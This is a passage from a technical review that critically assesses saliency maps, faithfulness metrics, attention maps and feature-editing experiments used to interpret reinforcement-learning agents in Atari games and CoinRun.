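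The tunnel's brightness on the map thus depended on its position on the screen, which contradicts the idea that the map showed a general tunnel detector. Unlike the other two case studies, this one has no correlations or significance tests. Atrey and colleagues conclude only that the hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels". This leaves open the possibility that the agent always digs on the same side, has rarely or never seen a tunnel on the other, and does aim at its usual one.

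Testing whether an agent aims requires looking at where it sends the ball. Tosch and colleagues had already done this in 2019, with an agent they trained using another algorithm, PPO. For each brick on the board, they removed all the others in its column, so that a single hit would complete a tunnel, and timed how long the agent took to hit the remaining brick. If the agent could build tunnels on purpose, they expected the times to be symmetrical along at least one axis of the board.

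The agent cleared one column in the centre very quickly. It was slower to clear the next column to the left and some bricks in the upper left, and it took about the same time to clear each of the others. When the team watched the games, they saw that the ball went to predictable places whatever the board looked like.

This contradicts the strategy claim for the PPO agent, at least if that claim means the agent aims at tunnels wherever they appear. A general inability to handle unfamiliar situations probably doesn't explain the result. Tosch and colleagues also launched the ball at 72 different angles, some of which the agent may never have encountered in training, and it coped with most of them. It scored nothing when the ball travelled horizontally, because the ball then never reaches the bricks or the paddle. It also had trouble with some vertical launches, where it bounced the ball up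 and down the middle of the board without making progress.

Nikulin and colleagues had suspected something similar about one of their own Breakout agents. They speculated, in a passage that Atrey and colleagues include in the survey, that the agent has no high-level concept of a tunnel and "simply strikes wherever it has managed to strike already". The PPO agent's habit of hitting the same places would produce tunnels in this way.

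### The displayed score in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man, where the player must cover all the passages while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues' saliency maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's figure. Amidar unfolds the same way every time, so an agent could use the score to track its progress along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues' second hypothesis was that their agent had learned to do this and therefore followed similar paths in every game.

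They changed the displayed number in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They froze it for the whole game at a number between 0 and 200.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They ran 50 samples and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play. All four changes reduced the reward, usually because the agent died earlier, while the brightness of the score stayed close to its normal pattern. They then measured the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. An asterisk marks correlations that were not significant at the 0.05 level.

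| Change to the score | Object maps | Blur-based maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to zero | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random number | 0.142 | −0.02* | 0.281 |
| Frozen | 0.041* | −0.02* | 0.286 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

In the main text, Atrey and colleagues write that the correlations for the object maps were insignificant in all but one case. But in their appendix, three of these four correlations have p-values below 0.001, and only the one for the frozen score is insignificant. All four correlations for the gradient maps are also significant.

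The mistake is clear, but correcting it doesn't make the relationship strong. Even a correlation of 0.286 means that one quantity accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. The p-values are also probably too small. They are consistent with a calculation that treats each of about 1,000 time steps as an independent data point, but successive steps of a game are too similar for that. Atrey and colleagues also set the brightness to zero for the remaining steps when the agent died early, which can by itself create a link between poor play and low brightness.

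A more serious problem is that the hypothesis doesn't predict a strong correlation. The map shows how much the agent's output depends on the score display. If the agent always depends on it, the display should be bright on the map whether the number is right or wrong, and a wrong number should lead to worse play, which is roughly what happened. The experimenters changed only the displayed number, so the drop in reward shows that the number affected the agent. The map was therefore right to mark the score, which upholds the location claim.

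It is still unclear whether the agent used the score to find its way. A frozen score contains no information about progress, so an agent that chooses its moves from the score should play much worse when it is frozen. Yet Atrey and colleagues single out the two changes that made the score jump around as the ones that degraded play. The agent may therefore have been sensitive to strange numbers without using the score as a guide. Comparing its routes under each condition could test this, but Atrey and colleagues summarised its behaviour by total reward.

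They are right about the narrower conclusion that an agent can play quite differently while its maps look almost the same, so a map alone doesn't show how the agent will behave. The appendix also quotes *Graying the black box*, which proposed testing reliance on the score more directly by training an agent on screens that leave it out.

### The distance of enemies in Amidar

Enemies in Amidar seemed brighter when they were close to the player. The third hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoided them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's brightness with its distance from the player, counted in horizontal plus vertical steps. They then edited the game to move salient enemies closer or further away.

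In the table, a negative correlation means the enemy was brighter when it was nearer. An asterisk again marks results that were not significant.

| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Blur-based maps, ordinary play | Blur-based maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036* | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298* | −0.191 | 0.132* |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.283 | −0.008* |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.320 | 0.003* |
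| 5 | 0.047* | −0.217 | 0.032* |

The figure −0.298 for the second enemy is almost certainly a misprint for −0.030, because the p-value next to it, 0.35, fits the value closer to zero.

Atrey and colleagues conclude from the object maps that there is "no correlation" between brightness and distance. That is too strong even for those maps, since the fourth enemy was clearly brighter when near and the third was slightly brighter when far away. They also report no correlation for the other two methods, which is wrong for the blur-based maps. On those maps, all five enemies were brighter when nearer, with p-values far below 0.001. The effect is modest, with distance accounting for about 4% to 10% of the variation in brightness, but a viewer who thought that nearby enemies lit up more would have been right.

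Moving the enemies was meant to test whether being closer made them brighter on the maps. On object maps, this made no significant difference to any enemy's brightness. On blur-based maps, only the first enemy became brighter when it was closer (p = 0.01), which is suggestive at most because there were five enemies to test. These tests used much less data than the 1,000 frames of ordinary play. The published correlation and p-value for the second enemy imply little more than 100 edited frames. A test that small could easily miss an effect as modest as the one in ordinary play.

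The corresponding results for gradient maps are unusable. For all five enemies, the appendix lists a slope of zero, a correlation of zero and a p-value of zero. A real regression can't produce this combination, because a slope of exactly zero has a p-value of 1. Most likely, either the brightness never varied or the calculation failed. Atrey and colleagues took the zeros as a sign that distance has no impact.

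The claim that nearby enemies are brighter must therefore be narrowed to blur-based maps in ordinary play. Even there, there is no good evidence that nearness causes the brightness, because an enemy's distance changes along with other things, such as the stage of the game and the part of the maze the player is in.

None of this shows whether the agent avoids enemies by noticing them. Tosch and colleagues tested that more directly, with an agent they had also trained using A2C. Enemies in Amidar normally follow fixed loops, so a player can stay safe by memorising where they will be. The team tried three other movement rules, in which enemies bounced in a simple pattern, turned at random, or chased the player on sight. They also ran a version where the enemies started close to the player.

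The agent at first did surprisingly well against these nearby enemies, but it was using the jump button, which lets the player pass an enemy unharmed. When the team disabled jumping, the player died quickly unless the enemies kept to their usual loops. Enemies that chase the player are harder for anyone to avoid, but the player also died quickly against enemies that turned at random. Tosch and colleagues concluded that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid enemies. For this agent, that contradicts the general form of the third hypothesis. It also makes the weak link between brightness and distance less surprising, because an agent that has memorised a safe route has little need to track how close the enemies are.

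Tosch and colleagues also tested an agent on Space Invaders, where three shields protect the player from enemy fire. Greydanus and colleagues had suggested that their own agent might monitor the area above its ship to tell whether it was protected. When Tosch and colleagues removed some or all of the shields, the agent they tested stayed in its usual places. But they found that random moves do fairly well in their version of the game, so the agent may have had little reason to learn to use the shields.

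### What the experiments can settle

Like the invisible-paddle test in Pong, these experiments used new agents, so they can contradict only general claims, such as that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. Seaquest agents, for example, differed in whether they learned to surface for oxygen, so testing a claim about one of them on another could easily give the wrong answer. The agent that Rupprecht and colleagues studied mostly suffocated. The one in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) had not learned to surface either, and its maps showed little activity on the oxygen bar. But the agent in *Graying the black box* surfaced when its oxygen was critically low, and Nikulin and colleagues reported the same of theirs.

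The teams whose claims the study lists do not seem to have published a rebuttal. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes the study as an evaluation of whether saliency maps were "true explanations" of an agent's behaviour, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* still cited it in 2025.

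Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps as an exploratory tool, to suggest hypotheses that other methods can test. The survey and the tunnel experiment justify this advice. They also make the stronger claim that the maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships" between concepts and behaviour. Their own Amidar experiment is a counterexample, because the maps marked the score and changing the score changed how the agent played.

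They also acknowledge that their method would not work well for repeated edits to agents with a memory, because such an agent can carry information from before the edit. Fourteen of the 46 claims came from Greydanus and colleagues and Mott and colleagues, who described agents with a memory.

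## Tests of the methods that make the maps, 2018 to 2026

While some researchers were inferring strategies from maps of Atari agents, others began to test whether the methods used to make such maps worked. The first tests, in 2018, used image classifiers. In 2021, Huber and colleagues ran a broad set of tests on Atari agents, and the blur method behind the best-known Atari claims failed some of them. But the tests turned out to have faults too, so a bad score doesn't always mean that the map is wrong.

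### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a neural network. A crisp outline of a bird in a saliency map is therefore no evidence that the classifier used the bird.

For their main test, they made a map for a trained classifier, replaced the weights of its output layer with random ones, and made the map again. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued to the bottom of the network. At each stage they measured how similar the new map was to the original, for example by comparing how the two maps ranked the pixels. If a method depends on what the network has learned, its map should change a lot.

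In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM uses gradients to find the regions of the network's last convolutional layer that affect the answer most. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at certain points on the way back to the pixels, which makes the picture cleaner. It failed, and its maps barely changed however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed.

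Two other methods multiply gradients by the brightness of the input. In their maps, the bird's outline was still visible after several layers had become random, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, changed almost at once.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that maps from a random network and a trained one can also look alike when the method that made them is not at fault. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so even a random network responds to it. A trained network responds to the digit because it determines the answer.

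Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which only part of the picture matters. In one, the network saw two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of five classes. Guided backpropagation marked both photos with a random network but only the espresso with the trained one. An edge detector would have outlined the baboon too, so the method passed on this task, though Yona and Greenfeld relied on example maps and gave no similarity scores.

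Their objection applies to simple games. A Pong screen contains little besides a ball, two paddles and the score, so maps of a trained and an untrained agent could look similar even if the method works.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, took 1,000 photos, blurred the regions that scored highest in each map, and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients on this test, although plain gradients do much better on tests that randomise the classifier's weights.

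One of the two reasons they give for the conflict is that noise scores well on the randomisation test. A method that ignored the network and returned new random noise each time would get a nearly perfect score, because two samples of random noise are uncorrelated. Gradients in deep networks resemble random noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise.

The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Regions with strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one region's activations are at least five times as large as those of another region with the same number of units. By a theorem in the paper, the chance that random weights let the weaker region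 outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 6%.

Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check on whether the weights affect a map, but they object to using its scores to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the test, and published a later version of the work as *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One repair reduces the influence of noise. The other compares how complex the maps are, on the assumption that a network that has learned something should produce a simpler map than a scrambled one. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the score as

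(complexity with random weights − complexity with learned weights) / complexity with learned weights.

If the complexity rises from 4 to 5, the score is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues report that both repairs made the test more reliable, but researchers don't agree on how to use them. *REPEAT* (2024) treats a high complexity score as good, while *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) treats a low one as good. The 2026 paper also reports that the original test and both repairs scored Grad-CAM at or near zero, whatever the classifier's accuracy, and concludes that none of the three suits Grad-CAM.

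### A defence of guided backpropagation

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) argued in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* that the edge-detector criticism doesn't seem to apply to game-playing agents. They compared six methods on agents that play Breakout and Seaquest, and guided backpropagation gave the best results.

The direct way to answer the criticism would have been to randomise an agent's weights and see whether the map changed, but their detailed list of experiments doesn't include this test. They mostly judged the maps by eye, and called a highlight "stable" if it appeared on most frames of a video. An edge detector would meet that standard too, because it would outline the ball in every frame.

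Some of their other observations are better evidence. One Seaquest agent stayed within a narrow band of depth and shot at whatever came from the left or right. In one frame, a fish in that band was bright on the map and two fish outside it were almost dark, whereas an edge detector would have outlined all three. The maps also helped with debugging. One agent was scoring more than 3,000 points, but the gradients in the part of its network that estimates value were strong and chaotic. This led the researchers to two programming errors there, which they would not have noticed from the score.

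These cases suggest that the maps depended on the agents' weights, which fits what Yona and Greenfeld found with photos. The further claim that the maps show what drives an agent's choices remains untested. Researchers could have tested it on the Seaquest agent by moving a fish into or out of the band and watching how the agent responded.

### The blur method and the output layer

When Huber and colleagues applied the randomisation test to methods that hide or blur parts of the picture, they knew of no earlier attempt to do so for any kind of network. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods on 1,000 states from each game:

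- *Occlusion* covers one small square at a time with a plain colour and records the Q-value of the chosen action.
- The *blur method* of Greydanus and colleagues blurs one small circle at a time and adds up the squared changes in all the action scores.
- *SARFA* also changes one small circle at a time, but uses a formula that concentrates on the chosen action.
- *RISE* hides many random parts of the screen at once, repeats this up to thousands of times, and marks the regions that were visible when the Q-value was high.
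- *LIME* divides the screen into patches, hides different combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from which patches are visible.

Most of the maps clearly depended on the learned weights. LIME did poorly on one of the three similarity measures, probably because it used the same patches every time and the measure picked up their edges. More seriously, the blur method's maps changed little when Huber and colleagues randomised the output layer, which turns the network's internal activations into scores for the actions.

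To find out why, they altered the method in two ways. Covering the circles in black instead of blurring them made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend far more on the output layer, which largely fixed the problem.

A likely explanation is that the output layer has a separate set of weights for each action. If these weights are random, the sum of the squared changes across many actions is roughly proportional to how much the blur disturbed the layer below. New random weights would give roughly the same sum, so the map would look much the same. A single action's score depends on only one set of weights, so replacing that set changes which disturbances affect the score.

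This weakens the claim that a bright region on such a map made the agent choose its action. The region is more likely to be one that disturbs the network generally. But the result doesn't carry over to every map that Greydanus and colleagues published. Their agents were actor-critic networks with a memory, not DQN agents. The map behind the "tunneling mode" claim in Breakout came from the critic, which has only one output, so there were no other actions to add up.

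### SARFA and the chess puzzles

*Explain Your Move* had already criticised the blur formula for counting every action, and proposed SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, as an alternative. SARFA first turns the action scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It then measures how much the probability of the chosen action *â* falls when part of the state is hidden:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).

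Next, it leaves out the chosen action, rescales the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1, and measures how much hiding the region changes their relative sizes. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if nothing changes. The final saliency is

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where K = 1 / (1 + D).

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either is low. A region should therefore be bright only if hiding it makes the chosen action less attractive without much changing how the alternatives compare with each other.

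In the earlier Pong frame, the scores are 2.0 for up, 1.0 for staying put and 0.5 for down, and the agent chooses up. The table compares the two formulas on three made-up regions.

| Scores after hiding the region (up, stay, down) | Blur formula | SARFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.4, 0.7 (the ball) | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 (all scores rise by 1) | 1.50 | 0 |
| 2.0, 1.0, 2.5 (only "down" improves) | 2.00 | 0.42 |

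For the ball, the probability of going up falls from 0.629 to 0.309, so Δp is 0.319. The other two actions keep almost the same proportions, which gives K = 0.995 and S = 0.48. SARFA also correctly ignores the region in the second row. In the third row, hiding the region leaves the score of the chosen action unchanged and only makes an alternative look better. K is supposed to penalise this, but the region's saliency is still nearly as high as the ball's, because the penalty has little effect when Δp is much smaller than K.

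The main evaluation of SARFA used 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the move, and a majority vote decided which pieces counted. SARFA matched the experts' choices better than the formulas of Greydanus et al. and Iyer et al. did. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In a second experiment, 40 weaker but experienced players tried to solve 15 puzzles, with or without a map of the chess program's choice of move.

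| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' formula | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues' formula | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

*Explain Your Move* describes the maps made with Iyer and colleagues' formula as slightly better than no map, but by these figures they were much worse. In any case, the experiment measured whether the maps pointed people towards the right move, which is useful for teaching chess.

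Neither experiment measured whether the maps showed what the program relied on. The experts marked the pieces that mattered to the puzzle, without examining how the program chose its move. If the program relied on something odd, a faithful map would differ from the experts' markings and score lower. The program was Stockfish 10, which searches through possible continuations and evaluates positions with hand-made rules rather than a network trained by reward.

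Agreement with experts is still stronger evidence in chess than it would be in Atari. If a sacrifice works only because a bishop guards an escape square, a program that found the sacrifice by calculation must depend on the bishop. But an Atari agent can score well by relying on a coincidental cue, such as the position of the opponent's paddle in Pong.

### Uncovering the screen bit by bit

Huber and colleagues tested fidelity with an *insertion metric*, which works backwards from a covered screen:

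1. Make a map of the frame and rank the pixels from most to least important.
2. Replace the whole frame with black or with random pixels.
3. Restore the 84 highest-ranked pixels, about 1.2% of the frame, run the network, and record its output for the action it chose on the original frame.
4. Restore the next 84 pixels and repeat until the whole frame is visible.
5. Plot the recorded outputs and calculate the area under the curve.

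If a map ranks the right pixels first, the output should rise early, giving a large area under the output curve. Huber and colleagues recorded the Q-value and the advantage separately, and used maps with random rankings as a baseline.

The random maps beat all five methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders when the test used random pixels as the cover and the advantage as the output. The table gives the mean areas for these two games. It includes two versions that Huber and colleagues added afterwards, occlusion with grey squares and SARFA with blurred circles.

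| Map | Frostbite, random pixels | Frostbite, black | Space Invaders, random pixels | Space Invaders, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Blur method | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| RISE | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| LIME, best of three versions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Occlusion, black squares | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| SARFA, black circles | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
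| Occlusion, grey squares (added) | 0.66 | 0.16 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| SARFA, blurred circles (added) | 0.73 | 0.30 | 1.02 | 0.44 |

The random maps did better by only 0.02 in each game, which is effectively a tie because results varied so much from frame to frame. The standard error of each average is about 0.03 to 0.04 in Frostbite and 0.09 to 0.14 in Space Invaders. A tie with random rankings is still a poor result, especially since Huber and colleagues had tuned the methods to do well on this metric.

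Flaws in the maps only partly explain the poor results, however. When the test covered pixels with black, every original method beat the random maps in both games. In Frostbite, SARFA with black circles had the best score of all when the cover was black, but it tied with one LIME version for the worst score among the original methods when the cover was random pixels. Changing its circles from black to blurred reversed this pattern. The methods did well when they hid parts of the picture in a way that resembled the test, which suggests that each map shows how the agent reacts to one type of damage to the picture.

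No method did well in every condition. SARFA was generally best for the advantage, occlusion and RISE were better for the Q-value, and LIME did best in Breakout. The maps also reflected the difference between the advantage and the Q-value. The other methods often marked the displayed score, which indicates how well the game is going, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did.

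The SARFA results are harder to interpret because the benchmark's appendix defines K as the divergence itself, whereas in *Explain Your Move* K falls as the divergence rises. This may be a mistake in the write-up. If the program also used the appendix's definition, Huber and colleagues tested a different formula from the one in *Explain Your Move*.

### Why measures of fidelity disagree

Huber and colleagues used two kinds of cover because *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) had found that saliency metrics for image classifiers are sensitive to how the tester hides the pixels. The problem has persisted in much newer networks. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested maps of a breast-scan classifier by removing the highest-ranked patches first and tracking the classifier's confidence. In this version of the test,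 a smaller area under the confidence curve is better.

With the patches painted black, the best method scored 0.346 and a random ranking 0.355, so the maps looked almost worthless. When the network skipped the patches instead, which its design allows, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. The scans and the network were the same in both tests, but the black patches were outside the brightness range of real scans, and the network's response to them had probably hidden the differences between the maps.

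The Atari benchmark may have a similar problem, because a half-restored frame full of random pixels is unlike anything the agents saw in training. A DQN agent can't skip part of its input, but a researcher can remove an object from the game itself, as Atrey and colleagues recommend.

Better ways of hiding features would not remove all the disagreement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Sufficiency* measures how much of the network's confidence remains when it is given only the highlighted features. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much its confidence falls when those features are removed. *Infidelity* measures how badly the importance scores predict the effects of many different changes to the input.

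A made-up Pong agent shows how the first two can conflict. When it can see everything, it moves up with 80% confidence. It can judge the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, and it also uses the position of its own paddle. One explanation highlights the opponent's paddle, and the other highlights the agent's own.

| Highlighted object | Confidence with only this object visible | Confidence with only this object hidden |
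|---|---|---|
| Opponent's paddle | 60% | 80% |
| Agent's own paddle | 30% | 60% |

The opponent's paddle scores higher on sufficiency because it supports most of the decision by itself, while the agent's own paddle scores higher on comprehensiveness because nothing else on the screen can replace it. Both measurements are correct. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation like "the paddle matters" could mean either, so someone has to decide which is meant before testing it. Their paper is about predictive models, with credit decisions as the main example, but the same ambiguity affects location claims about agents.

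Any method that hides one thing at a time can also miss redundant objects. Suppose an agent's score for going up is 0.8 if it can see the ball, the opponent's paddle or both, and 0 if it can see neither. Hiding either one leaves the score at 0.8, so both stay dark on the map. *Explain Your Move* acknowledges this weakness in SARFA.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this problem with hiding one object at a time by averaging each object's effect on the score over every order in which the objects could appear. Whichever object appears first raises the score by 0.8 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.4. If the agent used only the opponent's paddle, that paddle would get the full 0.8 and the ball would get 0. However, the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of objects, and someone still has to choose what the agent sees in place of a missing object.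 An unrealistic replacement can distort Shapley values just as it distorts the insertion metric.

### Attention maps as explanations

A separate dispute about attention maps began with networks that process text. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and other measures of a word's importance. For many texts, they also found very different weights that left the network's answer almost unchanged. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one text at a time while leaving the rest of the network alone, which shows little about what a network would learn. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to use different weights, and found that those weights were less useful to a simpler model than the ordinary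 ones.

Neither side showed that attention weights are always or never a good explanation, so the question has to be settled for each design. The breast-scan study includes two kinds of attention map, which scored 0.407 and 0.413 when the network skipped the highest-ranked patches, clearly better than a random ranking's 0.512. Attention maps aren't tied to a particular answer, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over all the possible diagnoses. The averaged maps did about as well as the attention maps.

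For game-playing agents, the most relevant test is still Mott and colleagues' removal of the weak attention weights. It showed that the agent can do without the dark regions of the attention maps, but not that it needs each bright region.

According to the summary in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) made maps of Atari agents by disturbing parts of the picture and compared them with records of where people looked. The maps became more like human gaze during training, and this trend correlated with better scores. The result is informative about learning, but agreement with human gaze, like agreement with chess experts, does not test a map's fidelity. Almost anything that changes steadily during training will also correlate with the score.

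### Turning maps into measurements

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses maps in a more promising way, replacing the picture with one number per object. The researchers start with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among the units in the layer below and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. They add up the relevance of all the pixels in an object, such as the ball, and average the result over the same 50 frames throughout training. Any change in the numbers must therefore come from the network's weights, which partly protects the method against the edge-detector problem.

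In Breakout, they compared four training algorithms, with ten agents per algorithm. About 60% of the relevance fell on the bricks for agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for those trained with A2C and PPO. If relevance reflects what the agents rely on, changing the bricks should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN agents much more.

The researchers tested this by changing the bricks' colour. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, the researchers changed the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which affected a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms.

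The researchers also built a version of Pong with two balls and trained agents with different rewards. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one of the balls, it usually went for the one with more relevance, even after they swapped the balls' colours. The main differences between the Breakout algorithms, and between the Pong agents, also appeared in maps made in three other ways.

Both experiments could have contradicted the maps and didn't, so the location claims are upheld. The Breakout evidence is limited, even with 40 agents, because the comparison is effectively between two families of algorithms, which differ in other ways that could make one of them sensitive to colour. The result also doesn't show which strategies the agents use. A DQN agent that depends on the colour of the bricks may be aiming at a gap in the wall, or it may just be using the bricks to estimate how much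 reward is left.

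## Features found inside agents that run levels and mazes, 2018 to 2023

The colour test in Breakout showed that some agents depend on the bricks, but not what their networks compute from them. To find that out, three teams studied the layers between the screen and the action in agents that run through platform levels, mazes and simulated rooms. All three also altered the internals they described, so their claims were tested more than most of the Atari claims. The parts they found usually did affect behaviour, but broader claims about the agents' goals, or why those parts had formed, did less well when tested.

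### Objects inside a CoinRun network

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies, lava and buzzsaws, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the right end. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an actor-critic network on the game and studied the third of its five convolutional layers. That layer's activations form a grid over the screen, with one number for each of 32 channels at every position.

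They first measured how much each activation contributed to the value estimate, which in this game is roughly the probability of finishing the level. Their method, integrated gradients, scales the whole layer up from zero to its actual activations in small steps and averages the slope of the value estimate along the way. For one activation *a*,

attribution of *a* = *a* × (average slope of V with respect to *a*).

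Unlike plain gradients, the attributions add up to the difference between the network's value estimate for the frame and its estimate with the whole layer set to zero.

Hilton and colleagues then compressed the 32 channels into a few "features", weighted mixes of channels that together reproduce most of the attributions. To name a feature, they collected the patches of screen where it responded most strongly. When they used four features, the patches showed buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right.

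These names are representation claims, and at this stage researchers chose them by looking at pictures, as with heat maps. Some names were loose, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", the label of one feature in a larger set of 16. A feature that responded to coins also responded to a white square in the top left corner, which the game draws when the agent moves right at full speed.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

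To test the names, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that the next layer could no longer read a chosen feature. If *v* is the feature's direction among the 32 channels, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²,

which removes whatever part of the activations lies along *v* and keeps the rest. Most features consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit came close to disconnecting that channel. If the buzzsaw feature really detects buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into them but otherwise play as before.

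The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause. Each row covers 10,000 levels. In the last row, the network is unedited, but the game doesn't draw the buzzsaws.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
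| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw deaths more than 30 times as common and hardly changed other failures. General damage to the network would have raised every kind of failure, so each edit also serves as a control for the other. However, removing the feature for left-moving enemies also raised the number of levels lost to right-moving ones, from about 12 to 97. This is probably because enemies can turn around, as Hilton and colleagues point out.

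The evidence therefore supports the claim that these two features detect hazards and help the agent avoid them. The stronger claim that the network detects buzzsaws through this feature holds only in part, because the edit caused only about 39% as many extra deaths as making buzzsaws invisible. Repeated editing raised this to about 50% before other abilities suffered, so the network must also detect buzzsaws in other ways.

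Hilton and colleagues also used the features to explain individual failures. In one, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late for the agent to avoid it. This explanation is convincing because the network has no memory of earlier frames. But Hilton and colleagues describe the examples as cherry-picked and didn't replay the level without the enemy, so these explanations count as untested.

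### Whether clear features need varied levels

Hilton and colleagues could name features in the layer that deals with objects, but struggled to do so elsewhere in the network. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects from level to level, while its graphics and rules stay much the same. This led them to propose the *diversity hypothesis*, that a network will usually develop features people can understand at a given level of abstraction, such as objects, if and only if its training varies enough at that level of abstraction.

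To test it, they varied the number of training levels across seven settings and trained two networks at each. Two researchers then judged whether each network's features responded to consistent objects and affected the value estimate sensibly. The table shows the averages of their results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
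| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The trend is strong, but the judgements behind it were rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

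The "only if" half, that clear features need diversity, held for objects in this one game. The "if" half, that diversity is enough to produce clear features, has less support. Hilton and colleagues retrained the network with randomly generated graphics, then used another technique to search for images that strongly activate a given unit. They hoped for recognisable pictures but still got featureless clouds of colour. They suspect that the game requires so little visual skill that the network can rely on small pixel patterns however varied the graphics are.

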